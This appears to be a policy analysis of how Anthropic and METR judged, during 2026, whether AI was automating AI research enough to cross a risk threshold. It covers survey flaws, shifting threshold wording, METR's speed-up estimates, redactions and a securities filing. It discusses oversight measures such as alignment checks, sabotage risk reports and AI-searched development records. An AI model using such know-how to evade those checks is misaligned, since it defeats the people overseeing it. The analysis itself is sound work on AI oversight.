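METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes that survey. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five chose an answer other than the most sceptical one, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

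The answer options alone make this weak evidence. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher within three months, all of them would have ticked the reassuring box. Only the five worrying answers were followed up, so mistakes were corrected in only one direction, though some of the other 11 employees may have misread the question too. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of those conversations. The wording may also have influenced people, since one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

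METR also objected to the question itself. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the research direction, progress could speed up enormously without a model replacing anyone completely.

METR (2026) still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports that the model was automating any dangerous field after it had been on sale for months. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. METR published its review on 8 May, about three months after Anthropic had decided that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

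### Version 3.0 and the new wording

Anthropic announced its decision about Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced both levels with a single threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the new threshold used the definition Anthropic had given the higher level. Anthropic changed the wording again during the summer.

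| Date | Wording | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, lower level | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | Tests of one model |
| March 2025, higher level | "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | The effect of one model on the pace of progress |
| February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | The effect of one model on the pace of progress |
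| By August 2026, first route | A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Tests of one model |
| By August 2026, second route | "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline pace | The pace across models, and how much of it is due to AI |

In April Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the later conditions for the second route. Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

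Anthropic's main reason for rewriting the policy was that no company can keep the overall risk low alone. If it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own future standards, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible". According to Williams and Freund, another reason was that Anthropic had an incentive never to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

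The new policy therefore dropped the implied promise to pause. At the research threshold, Anthropic planned to pursue ambitious security projects, systematically check its models' alignment, and keep complete records of critical AI development. It would use AI to search those records for signs of trouble. It promised to delay development only in particular circumstances, such as when it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have an equally capable model.

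Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the loss of the pause commitment, but they came to prefer honesty about what the company would do to a promise it wouldn't keep. The argument about incentives is persuasive, because a company will more readily admit to crossing a threshold if the consequences of admitting it are milder. But version 3.0 also dropped the entry-level researcher threshold without replacing it. That threshold had been useful as a step on the way to a doubling of progress, much like an alert level below a tripwire.

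### The August report and a factor of 1.97

Anthropic published its second risk report in August, covering its models up to 15 July. Claude was now writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found "noticeably less conviction", partly because the company's best task-based tests had saturated.

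Without useful tasks, Anthropic turned to judging the pace of progress from leading indicators, which are measures that change before new models' test scores do. In the spring, METR had recommended using some of these, such as how efficiently training methods use computing power. Anthropic said publicly that the indicators showed AI speeding up progress "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but it believed AI had since become a key reason the faster trend continued.

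The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

No available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2. Suppose a company's models used to gain 14 points a year on a capability index. After a year at 1.97 times that pace, they would score only 0.4 points lower than after a year at twice that pace, and a single model's score can be uncertain by several points. "Less than a factor of 2" accurately described the central estimate, but "about 2" would have been much more informative.

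In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

The two conclusions are compatible, since an early warning should come while the risk is still low. But the dispute over whether the models had crossed the threshold matters only because Anthropic's rule required a finding that they had. OpenAI acted on GPT-6 Astra when it could no longer rule out a critical cyber capability. Under a similar rule, Anthropic's private estimate would have triggered a response in August.

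### How METR measured the speed-up

METR had far more access for this work than it gets before a model's release. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, but they did not try the unreleased models.

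The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, about how task difficulty is distributed, for example, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later speed-up look too large.

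After considering the other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase by October, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

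These numbers aren't enough to determine whether Anthropic had met its threshold, because one of the policy's baselines is the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would have multiplied the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

| New pace compared with the old | Pace without AI | How much AI multiplies progress |
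|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

On this baseline, AI would have doubled progress only if the true figure were near the top of METR's range. Someone could accept METR's central estimate and still reasonably think Anthropic had not reached the threshold in October.

Other measures of the speed-up gave much larger numbers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that it was merging eight times as much code per day as it did from 2021 to 2024. He calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

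People can work much faster without the company's models improving faster by the same factor. Suppose AI speeds up half of the work needed for a better model by a factor of 12, while the other half, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The whole job then goes only about 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12)).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but it could not publish key measurements, its estimates of progress in training methods, or forecasts for future models. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that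 it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, which gives readers another reason to want to see the evidence.

### Met for the company, not met by the model

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner compares three versions of the company's prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models.

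In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic added that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers.

Both statements can be true because there are two routes to meeting the threshold. The system card is about one model, while the filing is about the whole company's pace of progress, which Anthropic may "observe or expect" to double. Suppose a company's models normally gain 14 points a year, and it has good reason to expect a gain of 28 points over the next year. The company would then meet the threshold by the second route if AI accounted for enough of the speedup, even if none of its current models could replace a research team.

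Allowing for expectations makes the threshold a better early warning. In the forecast for Claude Fable 5, the band of normal results extended 2.5 points above a trend of 14 points a year. If the pace doubled, typical new models would reach the edge of that band after about two months, and much of the research behind them would have been done even earlier. A company that waited for clear evidence in its test scores would be responding to work it had finished months before.

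A decision based on expectations is also much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when. The forecasts that could have provided these details were among the material METR could not publish. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company said only that it was still "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow.

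It is unclear whether the announcement triggers the policy's requirement for outside review. In version 3.0, that requirement applied to models that had already crossed the threshold, whereas Anthropic's November finding was about models it expected to have. Anthropic should resolve this by treating the finding as sufficient to trigger review, because outsiders can't examine future models themselves.

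### Secrecy and its critics

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason is a serious one for a company worried about the speed of AI progress, because publishing the methods that doubled Anthropic's pace could double other companies' pace too.

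Brinsa objects that outsiders see very little of the evidence, and see it late. If models help to build their successors, oversight has to happen between an advance inside a company and its disclosure. METR's verdict on the July models came 113 days after the date it applied to. On the trend METR measured, the length of tasks that models could do would have doubled in that time.

Anthropic's argument justifies hiding methods much better than it justifies hiding results. A rival would learn little it could use from a statement such as "we expect progress to be 2 to 2.5 times the baseline within six months", but readers could later use it to judge Anthropic's forecast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly asks the company to publish the exact question in its staff productivity survey and how long people spent answering, or to say plainly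 that the survey means little.

Critics also depend on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credits the company with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information in August that it didn't have to reveal. Without the two risk reports and METR's access, nobody outside the company would know that the private estimate was so close to two.

### What failed first

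Anthropic's AI research tests were nearly saturated by Opus 4.5, before anyone had to argue about surveys, baselines or redactions. The company had described the dangerous capability in words, but it had set no alarm in advance and had no rule for what to do once models passed the tests meant to show they lacked it. It treated saturation mainly as the loss of a way to measure models, when it was also a warning.

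Harder tasks could have given a clearer signal. Suppose Anthropic had built 40 tasks of 160 hours each by February 2026, and a model's odds of success halved with each doubling of task length. With a 12-hour horizon, Opus 4.6 would have passed about three, enough to trigger an alarm set at three passes nine months before the filing. A model with November's 40-hour horizon would have passed about eight. If the odds instead fell to a quarter with each doubling, Opus 4.6 would probably have passed none and the November model about two, so the alarm might not have gone off all year.

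Such tasks were scarce everywhere. In June, METR had too few to set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5, and Kinniment and colleagues published its updated measurements ten days after Anthropic declared the threshold met.

No set of tasks could have measured the doubling, because how fast a company improves its models depends on how its staff use AI, how much computing power they have, and which parts of the work still depend on people. Models can also fail at choosing research directions and still speed up the rest of the work. The AI agents that failed to match two research papers in July did all the engineering without help. A library that counted only finished research would have recorded two failures and missed the engineering that AI was already doing. The library needs separate tasks for engineering, running experiments and judgement, with passes on the first two counting towards an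 alert.

The easiest improvement would have required no new tasks. In 2025 Anthropic could have committed in writing to start building the safeguards planned for the threshold, and to bring in outside reviewers, once models passed most of its research tests. It made a smaller commitment of this kind when it released Opus 4.5, promising a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model. A broader commitment would have started the work on safeguards and the outside review by February 2026, when Anthropic was relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold.
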